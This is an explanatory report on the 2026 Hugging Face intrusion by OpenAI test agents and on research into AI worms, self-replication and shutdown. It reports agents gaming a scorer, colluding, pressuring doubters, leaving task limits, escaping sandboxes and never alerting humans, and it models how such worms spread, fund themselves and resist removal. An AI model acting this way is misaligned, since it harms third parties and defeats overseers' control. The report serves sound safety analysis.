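The intrusion came two weeks after the June alert. The responders had found the right test and noticed that the agents were communicating, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. Stopping it that day would not have been enough to prevent the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started on 7 July or later.

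According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team saw signs in May that the agents were communicating, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that this was happening or why it mattered. The missed chance in May may have mattered more than the one in July, because OpenAI was training the research model in May and June. Agents in training could already reach one another and the internet, and they sometimes earned rewards for getting round the limits of a task. OpenAI later found that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Responding promptly in May might have produced a less troublesome model as well as a better sandbox.

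### Three days inside Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. About 1,200 of them came into contact with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 10 July an agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the systems that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

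Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, from 3,779 on 9 July to a peak of 7,677 on 11 July, more than five a minute. About 12,700 of the actions took place during the three-day intrusion. The rest were mostly preparation, including taking over an outside computer that the agents used as a base.

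The damage was limited because the agents were looking for something specific. They held credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services and internal messaging. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes.

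Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as a system of autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a commercial or an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, instead.

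OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event.

### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that this was only part of their aim, judging by what the agents gave as their purposes in their written reasoning. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Most hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scoring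 worked so they could fool it.

The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have passed with the answers they had before the attack, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 percent were mainly trying to understand the scoring, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. They still suggest that hiding the answers better would not have removed the main incentive. Letting agents report a task as impossible without penalty might have done more.

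Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One of them continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the agents in contact during the main phase joined the attack.

A few agents refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information. The agents still went on breaking into a company's servers. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

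The incident combined two of the three paths to loss of control that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes. The agents pursued a passing score instead of the skill it was meant to measure, and they led one another to take actions that some had doubted. In one exchange, an agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

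### What the independent investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had the agents' messages and uncensored transcripts, far more than outsiders usually get. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of the relevant agents' communication from 7 to 13 July, although most had small gaps and some were unreliable in places.

OpenAI chose the period the questions covered, which ended on 13 July. The investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the investigators could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say that, except where marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

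They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They caught it making ordinary errors but noticed no deliberate deception, though they acknowledge that they might have missed it. The account of the agents' motives depends largely on this model's judgement, but the basic facts do not, since Hugging Face's records confirm the intrusion.

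METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their finding that the agents recognised they were outside the task reflects badly on OpenAI, which is some evidence that these pressures did not determine the result.

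### Whether it was a warning shot

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) advised policymakers to treat the incident as a warning shot, and OpenAI also calls it one. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe it as the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. Ajeya Cotra, speaking personally and not for METR, called it a major warning shot and fears that later groups of agents may hide their activity so well that there is no second warning.

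One objection is that OpenAI had set the agents to hack and had deliberately turned off safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) points out. This matters a lot for judging OpenAI's products, because early experiments after the incident found that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of those products. With the same reduction in July, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. Perhaps none would have, since most of the 700 joined an effort that others had started.

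But the objection is much weaker for autonomous cyber weapons. Someone building a weapon wants it to hack and has no use for safeguards that prevent this. A criminal's test network is also unlikely to be better isolated than OpenAI's. In these respects, the July test was closer to weapon development than to ordinary use of AI. The main difference was scale, since few gangs could run tens of thousands of capable agents for days, and the number of agents contributed to what they achieved.

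Critics also argue that the isolation was faulty, so the lesson is about carelessness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, agrees that people in the industry had long expected such an incident, but says the best researchers still do not know how to prevent one.

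These positions can be reconciled. Nobody knows how to train a persistent agent that reliably stays within its task, but OpenAI could have kept the agents off the internet by running the test on computers with no outside connection. That would not have been hard, but it would have been less convenient, because agents often need to install software, and it might have made the test less realistic.

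Companies may like to disclose such incidents because they advertise how powerful the models are. This possibility does not cast much doubt on the events, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before either company knew that OpenAI was involved. But it could influence how OpenAI tells the story. Its report dwells on what the "collective" of agents achieved, which makes the failure sound less like an overlooked alert.

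### What kind of accident it was

The incident fits the definition of accidental release better than the Morris worm does. Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, asks how the incident differs from the worm, which it calls "also an experiment that escaped the lab". One difference is that Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI's staff meant the agents to stay inside the test.

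This difference is also relevant to Schneier's other question, why US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the law used against Morris. To convict Morris, prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, but they would struggle to prove even that about anyone at OpenAI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible similar gap in a 1990 British computer crime law, which may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system.

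An accident can also look exactly like an attack to the victim. For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it had no way to tell that the cause was an OpenAI test that had gone wrong. Schneier suggests that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If a model escaped from a military programme such as ECHOTRIBBLE, its makers might have to persuade a hostile government within days that they had not meant to attack.

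The case provides much less evidence about what happens after a release. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and neither company reported that the agents had copied their models elsewhere. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but do not know the cause. Recorded actions that day fell to about half the previous day's total, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It is therefore unclear how long Hugging Face would have needed to expel the agents if they had all kept running.

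OpenAI could still stop its agents, and it began ending the test runs less than six hours after the alert on 19 July. Until then, it had not understood that it needed to stop them. A small group with no monitoring team might take longer to find out, especially if its agents attacked a victim that did not disclose the intrusion.

### Changes at OpenAI and a lawsuit

OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model on 25 July and locked away the model's files. The company also removed the shared software service from the research system, restricted internet access and paused some training of its newest models. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, was still on hold at the end of August.

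OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

Another alert alone might not have helped much, given what happened to the one on 27 June. A change in the rules for responders may matter more. In June, the run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects responders who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

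On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he accuses the company of breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta rejects the explanation of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

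California wants each defendant to pay a $2,500 penalty per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count violations quite differently, but the state's other demands look more serious for OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones.

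OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter in late November. There is no sign of a ruling, so the claims remain allegations.

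### Other agents that went outside their tasks

OpenAI has acknowledged to California officials more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, according to the state's complaint. These were not 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. In one incident mentioned in the complaint, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in another case, OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

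OpenAI's agents had also accessed Hugging Face earlier, on 26 May, when agents in unrelated research found exposed credentials for the site and used them to create files there. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but the May incident makes it less likely that July's agents behaved as they did only because ExploitGym had set them to hack. One agent that tried to break its limits in May had been asked to complete a spreadsheet. It could not open the files it needed, so it tried to attack the shared software service to reach them.

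On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents running on a different research model found access material that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's network. They used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. These agents had no part in the original attack, but they could continue from where it stopped because nobody had yet found and removed that material.

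## Whether a released agent could spread and keep itself running

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could end the attack by ending the test. An agent that outlasted its operator would have no such host. It would need computers powerful enough to run its model, new machines to break into as people cleaned the old ones, money or stolen resources for whatever it could not take over, and enough reliability not to break itself. It could fail to meet any of these needs, but strength in one area can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, an agent with money can rent a computer instead of breaking into one.

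### Early tests of copying

The earliest experiments tested only whether a model could copy itself onto a computer it could already use. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems this task, along with tools and instructions, and 11 succeeded. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70 percent of its attempts under these conditions.

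*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a full working replica without human supervision. The replica includes the model's files, the agent's code and the software they run on. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, instead considers agents that copy only their instructions, because model files are so large. Those copies are quick to make, but they stop working when they lose access to the model.

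AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2025 the best models did consistently well at tasks involved in obtaining computing power, such as navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers, but struggled to copy themselves onto those computers and keep their access. AISI's overall measure of this ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to Air and colleagues, but AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

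The absence of spontaneous attempts to replicate is weak evidence about weapons, since a weapon's builder can instruct the agent to copy itself. It is more relevant to accidents, because an agent that escaped without such an instruction might have no reason to spread, though an ordinary task could give it one. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

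### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an AI worm that both breaks into computers and copies itself. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built the worm and released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

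On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 percent) and launched working copies of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper and several news stories give the first figure as 73.8 percent of the network, but that number matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm identified. In two of the runs, the worm reached a seventh generation of copies.

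Only 44 percent of the worm's individual break-in attempts succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it had found the right flaw but written faulty attack code. It still took 70 percent of the machines in a week because other copies kept retrying machines that earlier copies had failed to break into. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance, five attempts on each machine would take about 94 percent of them, so either the worm ran out of time or some machines were much harder than others. If some were much harder, repeated attempts help less than the average success rate suggests.

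The most worrying result is that the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers had given it access to published information about these flaws. A worm like this could therefore exploit flaws that its model did not learn about in training and that its author did not know about at release.

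The researchers also supplied a good deal that a real worm would have to find or do without:

- Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and every machine could reach every other.
- No defensive software ran, and nobody responded to the intrusions.
- The model was unreliable at installing its own software, so the researchers wrote tools for that job. With these, the worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it controlled.
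- A shared pool of graphics processors outside the simulated company ran the model.

The last point matters most for whether the worm could support itself. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts, but the researchers had given it the administrator's password. No single run therefore included the whole cycle, in which the worm breaks into a machine, starts its own model there and uses that model to attack the next machine.

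The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Guan and colleagues report that the number of machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, whereas an outbreak should accelerate as each new copy infects others. This was probably because the pool could answer only about ten queries at a time for each run, however many copies were waiting. If so, the experiment cannot show how quickly a worm would grow when each captured processor adds to its capacity. Such a worm might accelerate, or it might start far more slowly with only one processor to run the model.

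### Finding machines that can run the model

A month earlier, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade had run the complete cycle on simpler targets. Their agents had to break into a web server, obtain login details stored there, and set up a working copy of a model on the same machine. Each server had one easy flaw and no defences. The researchers told the agents which server to attack and told them to replicate. The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The closed models could not because their makers keep the files private, so they installed a copy of the largest Qwen model instead.

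| Attacking model | What it copied | Runs that ended with a working copy, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
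| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Leaving out refusals raises the success rates of some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 7 percent. For a weapon, the higher rate is probably still the better guide, because a determined builder can reword the request or train the refusals away.

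Breaking in was not the main difficulty. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64 percent of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. Its files came to about 119 gigabytes, and the agents often failed while finding them, moving them or starting the new copy. (Any real server would be harder to enter than these, so the balance could easily be different outside the laboratory.)

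Air and colleagues also showed that a copy can make further copies. They gave the 27-billion-parameter model one instruction on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. Every machine had a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers had set each one up to lead to the next, so the test shows that this kind of spread is possible but not how often it would happen. In separate trials with the largest Qwen model, the second link succeeded 9 percent of the time and the third 6 percent.

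On the internet, the agent would have to find such machines itself. A target would need a suitable processor, a connection the agent could reach and a flaw it could exploit. Air and colleagues think that finding servers with all three is probably the main obstacle. Suitable processors exist in large numbers. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors shipped in four years. But many are in the guarded data centres of large technology companies, and ordinary office computers have nothing comparable.

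A worm can partly get around this shortage by running its AI model on a few powerful machines and having the copies on weaker machines use it remotely. In the Toronto network, only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor, and copies on the others sent their model queries elsewhere. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects a similar arrangement inside victims' networks, with a small program on each machine taking instructions from a model running somewhere else. This lets a worm spread to more machines but doesn't add to its computing power. If people remove it from the few powerful machines, the remaining copies have no model to use.

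An agent could also use a model small enough to run on cheap devices, which Anthropic tested in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters set up a model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a page of text would take about half an hour.

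In a third test, GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, spread across a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. However, the researchers had deliberately left the devices open, and GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server and planted a much smaller model on each device. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the whole sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it, and no model small enough to fit on the devices could complete it alone.

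Slow devices could still run many agents if enough of them worked together. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* mentions Kimwolf, an existing network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them Android boxes. If all of these could run a model in groups of 15, they would support about 133,000 very slow agents. An agent that took days over each new target would be too slow to steal data before anyone noticed, but that delay might not hinder a worm on devices that nobody checks.

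### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

A worm's spread can be modeled like an epidemic's, using *R*, the average number of new machines the worm enters from each infected machine before someone cleans it. The outbreak can keep growing only if *R* is greater than 1. If *R* is less than 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the worm dies out.

For an AI worm, it makes sense to count only the machines that run the model, since the others depend on them. Then

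*R* = *a* × *v* × *s* × *g* × *T*,

where *a* is the number of attacks per day that one model-running machine can support, *v* is the share of the targets that have a flaw the worm can use, *s* is the chance that an attack on such a target succeeds, *g* is the share of entered machines on which the worm can start its own model, and *T* is the number of days before someone cleans the machine.

Suppose that *a* is 10, *v* is 20 percent, *s* is 50 percent, *g* is 20 percent and *T* is 10 days. From each machine that runs the model, the worm then enters one new machine a day. One in five of those can run the model, so the original produces two successors in the ten days before someone cleans it, and *R* is 2. These numbers are invented. The table changes one to three of them at a time, and its values are also invented.

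| Case | Calculation | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 10 | 2.0 |
| Scarce processors: the worm can run its model on 1 in 50 machines, not 1 in 5 | 10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.02 × 10 | 0.2 |
| Patching cuts the share of flawed targets to 8% | 10 × 0.08 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 10 | 0.8 |
| People clean machines after 4 days | 10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 4 | 0.8 |
| Some patching (12%) and somewhat faster cleaning (6 days) | 10 × 0.12 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 6 | 0.72 |
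| Scarce processors, but a model that works twice as fast and succeeds 90% of the time | 20 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.02 × 10 | 0.72 |

Because the terms multiply, defenders can stop this worm with a moderate improvement in both patching and cleaning or a large improvement in either. Multiplication also helps the attacker when several things improve together, although in the last case even a much better model can't make up for a severe shortage of processors.

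An outbreak can do harm even if it dies out. When *R* is below 1, one starting machine leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) model-running machines, including itself. In the case with four-day cleaning, that is five machines. Each lets the worm enter four machines, so it enters about 20 in total. If it were released on 1,000 machines at once, it would be expected to enter about 20,000 before dying out.

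An *R* above 1 doesn't guarantee survival either. If the worm in the starting case enters machines at random moments, about one release in five dies out by chance, because the first machine or its few successors fail to infect others in time. Dying out is extremely unlikely if the worm starts on ten machines. An accident that begins with one escaped copy is therefore more likely to die out than a deliberate release of the same program on many machines.

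An AI agent that could exploit many flaws would be harder to stop by patching. WannaCry depended on one main flaw, so an organisation could bring *v* close to zero by installing one fix. If the flawed 20 percent of targets were instead spread evenly over ten different flaws, and the worm could use them all, installing one fix everywhere would only lower *v* to 18 percent and *R* from 2 to 1.8. Cleaning a machine without fixing its flaw also leaves it open to reinfection, as administrators fighting the Morris worm discovered.

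Suppose a small, slow model running on household devices can make one attack a day. A fifth of its targets have the flaw it exploits, 20 percent of its attacks on those targets succeed, and half of the devices it enters can run it. If people clean each device after ten days, *R* is only 0.2. If a device stays infected for 200 days because its owner never notices, *R* is 4. Each device would take about 50 days to produce a successor, so the outbreak would grow, but very slowly.

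Copying speed probably doesn't limit how fast larger models could spread. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A worm that doubled every hour would pass a billion copies in 30 hours, so it would run out of suitable machines almost at once. It would then spend nearly all its time finding and entering new targets.

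*R* should fall as the easiest targets disappear and defenders react. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy imagines that escaped HACCAs might end up as the "roaches of the internet", overrunning unprotected machines while constant pressure keeps their number stable. *R* would then stay at about 1.

### Money and stolen resources

A worm with an *R* above 1 needs no money because it runs entirely on its victims' machines, so Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero. A worm with an *R* slightly below 1 could keep running if it could pay to replace the machines it loses.

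Renting machines to make up for an agent's losses would cost little by the standards of organised crime. Air and colleagues report that the processor their 27-billion-parameter model used rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 a month. Suppose an agent maintains 100 such machines, loses ten a day to cleaning, and has an *R* of 0.8. It captures eight replacements a day and has to rent two. If each rented machine also lasts ten days, the agent is renting about 20 at any time, for a total of $480 to $960 a day.

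To earn and use that money, the agent needs somewhere to receive payments and a computing provider that will accept its money. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that ordinary cloud companies check their customers' identities, and that in tests AI agents have struggled to get past those checks. Computing markets that take cryptocurrency require less identification but have far fewer suitable chips. Stolen money also has to reach the agent in a form it can use, and laundering large sums may require people, who could steal the money or go to the police.

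The institute therefore thinks that stealing other people's cloud accounts may suit such an agent better, because it is already good at breaking into systems. The stolen keys and hijacked models of 2026 show that this works until the owners notice. Stolen access comes in bursts, and an agent that uses it up as fast as it steals it will stop running if it loses one source before finding the next. A human operator can switch everything off during a bad month and restart later, but an agent with nowhere to run cannot restart itself unless it has left a dormant copy somewhere.

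### Staying in working order

An agent also has to avoid damaging itself, its copies or the machines it depends on. Some of the Toronto worm's later attempts failed on services that an earlier copy's attack had probably left unresponsive. On its own, the worm's model also failed to retain passwords it had found, repeated failed attacks and lost track of which machine it was working on. To address this, the researchers built software that stored its findings, limited its repetitions and made it finish one stage before starting the next. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, had found similar obstacles in a range of models, which had trouble retaining context and making decisions when several agents worked together.

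Much of the worm's reliability therefore came from the researchers' software, not the model. Someone building a weapon can write such software too, so this finding offers little reassurance about weapons. It is more reassuring about an agent that escapes from some other task without such software.

When an agent copies itself, an error that stops one copy in 20 lowers *R* by only 5 percent, so a worm that spreads well can tolerate it. An error that all copies share is much worse for the worm because they may all fail together. This could happen if they all need a package that disappears from the internet, or if they all mistake the same defensive program for an empty machine.

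Copies may also change. Guan and colleagues did not ask their worm to improve its own code, but it sometimes rewrote that code when an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. The researchers could no longer trust the worm's own records, so they checked each machine directly. If copies passed such changes on, something like natural selection would follow. Changes that stopped a copy from spreading would disappear with that copy, and changes that removed a limit on spreading would become more common. This is a risk for a builder who relies on a rule such as "never enter a hospital", because a copy that loses the rule has more targets.

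The worm can also improve by passing on what it learns from one generation to the next. 24 Chasa reports that in Anthropic's tests, the success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when new copies received records of what earlier copies had done. The improvement came without retraining the model, and records are much easier to pass on than new model files.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also raises the possibility that an agent's goals could drift as it runs for a long time without an operator. Drift might make the agent more or less dangerous. To remain a threat for months, it would have to keep pursuing something harmful fairly consistently, and no experiment has run nearly long enough to show whether current models would.

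### How much of this carries over to real networks

People worried about replication well before the worms of 2026. According to Air and colleagues, METR described "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat in 2024. AI companies have since given it less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and had dropped it from those thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches. These changes did not reduce the danger, and both companies made them before or around the time that models began to complete the whole replication cycle in tests.

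In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy judged that early HACCAs would probably struggle to cover their own costs and might stop running before doing much damage. Three months later, Guan and colleagues gave a much less reassuring assessment. They attribute their worm's failures to the limits of a small model and expect those limits to shrink as models get better at writing code.

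The two views are about different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to. A HACCA has the skills of a criminal organisation, which for now requires a large model that few machines can run. The Toronto worm used a model that fits on one processor, so more machines could run it, but it was clumsy and only attacked machines with known types of flaw. The institute's pessimism about an early HACCA's chances could be right even if a simpler worm spreads well.

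Guan and colleagues have good reason to expect fewer faults in attack code, given the rise from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6 nine months later. But better coding alone would not put graphics processors in office computers, connect machines that a company has separated, or delay the people who clean infected ones. Those limits will ease only if small models become good enough for agents to run on many more machines, or if agents learn to avoid notice. The Toronto researchers deliberately left concealment out of their worm, so it is unclear how much concealment would help.

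Security professionals mostly accept that AI can help a worm spread, but doubt that the Toronto worm would do as well on real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, told Fortune in *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) that AI-driven spread is a real and growing capability, but pointed out that the Toronto worm had attacked intentionally vulnerable targets in a controlled environment. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet argues that real networks are "messy", with inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools that get in a worm's way. Horwitz expects attackers to use AI for separate parts of an attack before anyone releases a worm like Toronto's.

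But a messy network can also help an attacker. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security says in the same article that large companies are full of exceptions, forgotten devices and old systems, and these are the weaknesses that the worm exploited. Horwitz's point is stronger for networks that have working security tools and internal barriers, and the Toronto network had neither.

Anthropic's October results divided experts more sharply, partly because of what the company said about them. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" within a year, using a persistent network of hijacked machines. The company then forecast that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, though it expected them to spread slowly, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate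 without access to data centres*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, saw "vendor exaggeration", according to Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. In the same article, Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found it worrying that a worm could improvise ways into devices, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown but not zero. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have expected the danger to become serious around the summer of 2027.

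Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, objects to the word "self-replicating". In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bailey argues that Anthropic did not show full propagation, because its system shared a model among devices instead of putting an exact working copy on each. Bailey expects real versions to install a small program on most devices, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. That would make them more like the networks of hijacked devices that criminals already run, such as Mirai in 2016. Mirai worked on many types of device, but its creators had to adapt it to each one. An AI system could do that work, which in Bailey's view would change the economics of attacks more than their nature.

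Bailey expects self-replicating models to arrive in some form, but adds that even misbehaving agents would struggle against properly secured devices. Many devices are not properly secured, and the Mirai malware infected hundreds of thousands of them.

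## Whether its makers or defenders could shut it down

An agent that spreads well and keeps itself running might still have an off switch, or defenders might find a way to disable it. Dubber and Lazar fear that defenders could never be sure they had succeeded. They argue that once an agent has copied itself across many networks, nobody can disable it by cutting one connection or seizing one machine. The surviving copies could replace the lost ones, and removing them all might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

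In a *Foreign Affairs* essay excerpted in QOSHE's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), Rosen and Kraprayoon argue that the properties that make AI agents capable also make them difficult to stop. The agents could work faster than human defenders, or lie dormant in important industries for a long time before deleting data on a huge scale.

The argument that such an agent couldn't be shut down rests on five claims: it may have no command channel to cut, its copies may sit in many countries, it has so many ways into computers that one fix won't stop it, it acts faster than people respond, and it may be unclear whose it is. Even if all five are true, defenders could still partly succeed, because "stopping" an attack tool can mean preventing harm, preventing further spread or removing every copy. With the Conficker worm, defenders prevented most of the harm they feared but failed badly at removing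 every copy.

### Conficker, a worm cut off from its author

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. About 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. By then a second version could also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, so the fix alone no longer protected people. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives estimates of 5 to 15 million infected computers.

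The Conficker worm did little by itself. Each day, every infected computer generated the same list of 250 website addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those addresses to send new orders, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. Researchers worked out how the worm generated its list. Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses then formed the Conficker Working Group to register the addresses first. The group pointed the addresses at its own servers, which recorded every computer that contacted them.

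In March 2009 the group missed addresses on two days, which helped the author move nearly a million computers to a new version. That version produced 50,000 addresses a day, under the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the managers of those domains to cooperate, and most did.

If the group had blocked each address with 99.99 percent reliability, it would have blocked every address on about 98 percent of days with a daily list of 250, but on less than 1 percent of days with a list of 50,000. The longer list also had a drawback for the author, because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses. An address that slipped through would therefore reach only about 1 percent of the computers that day.

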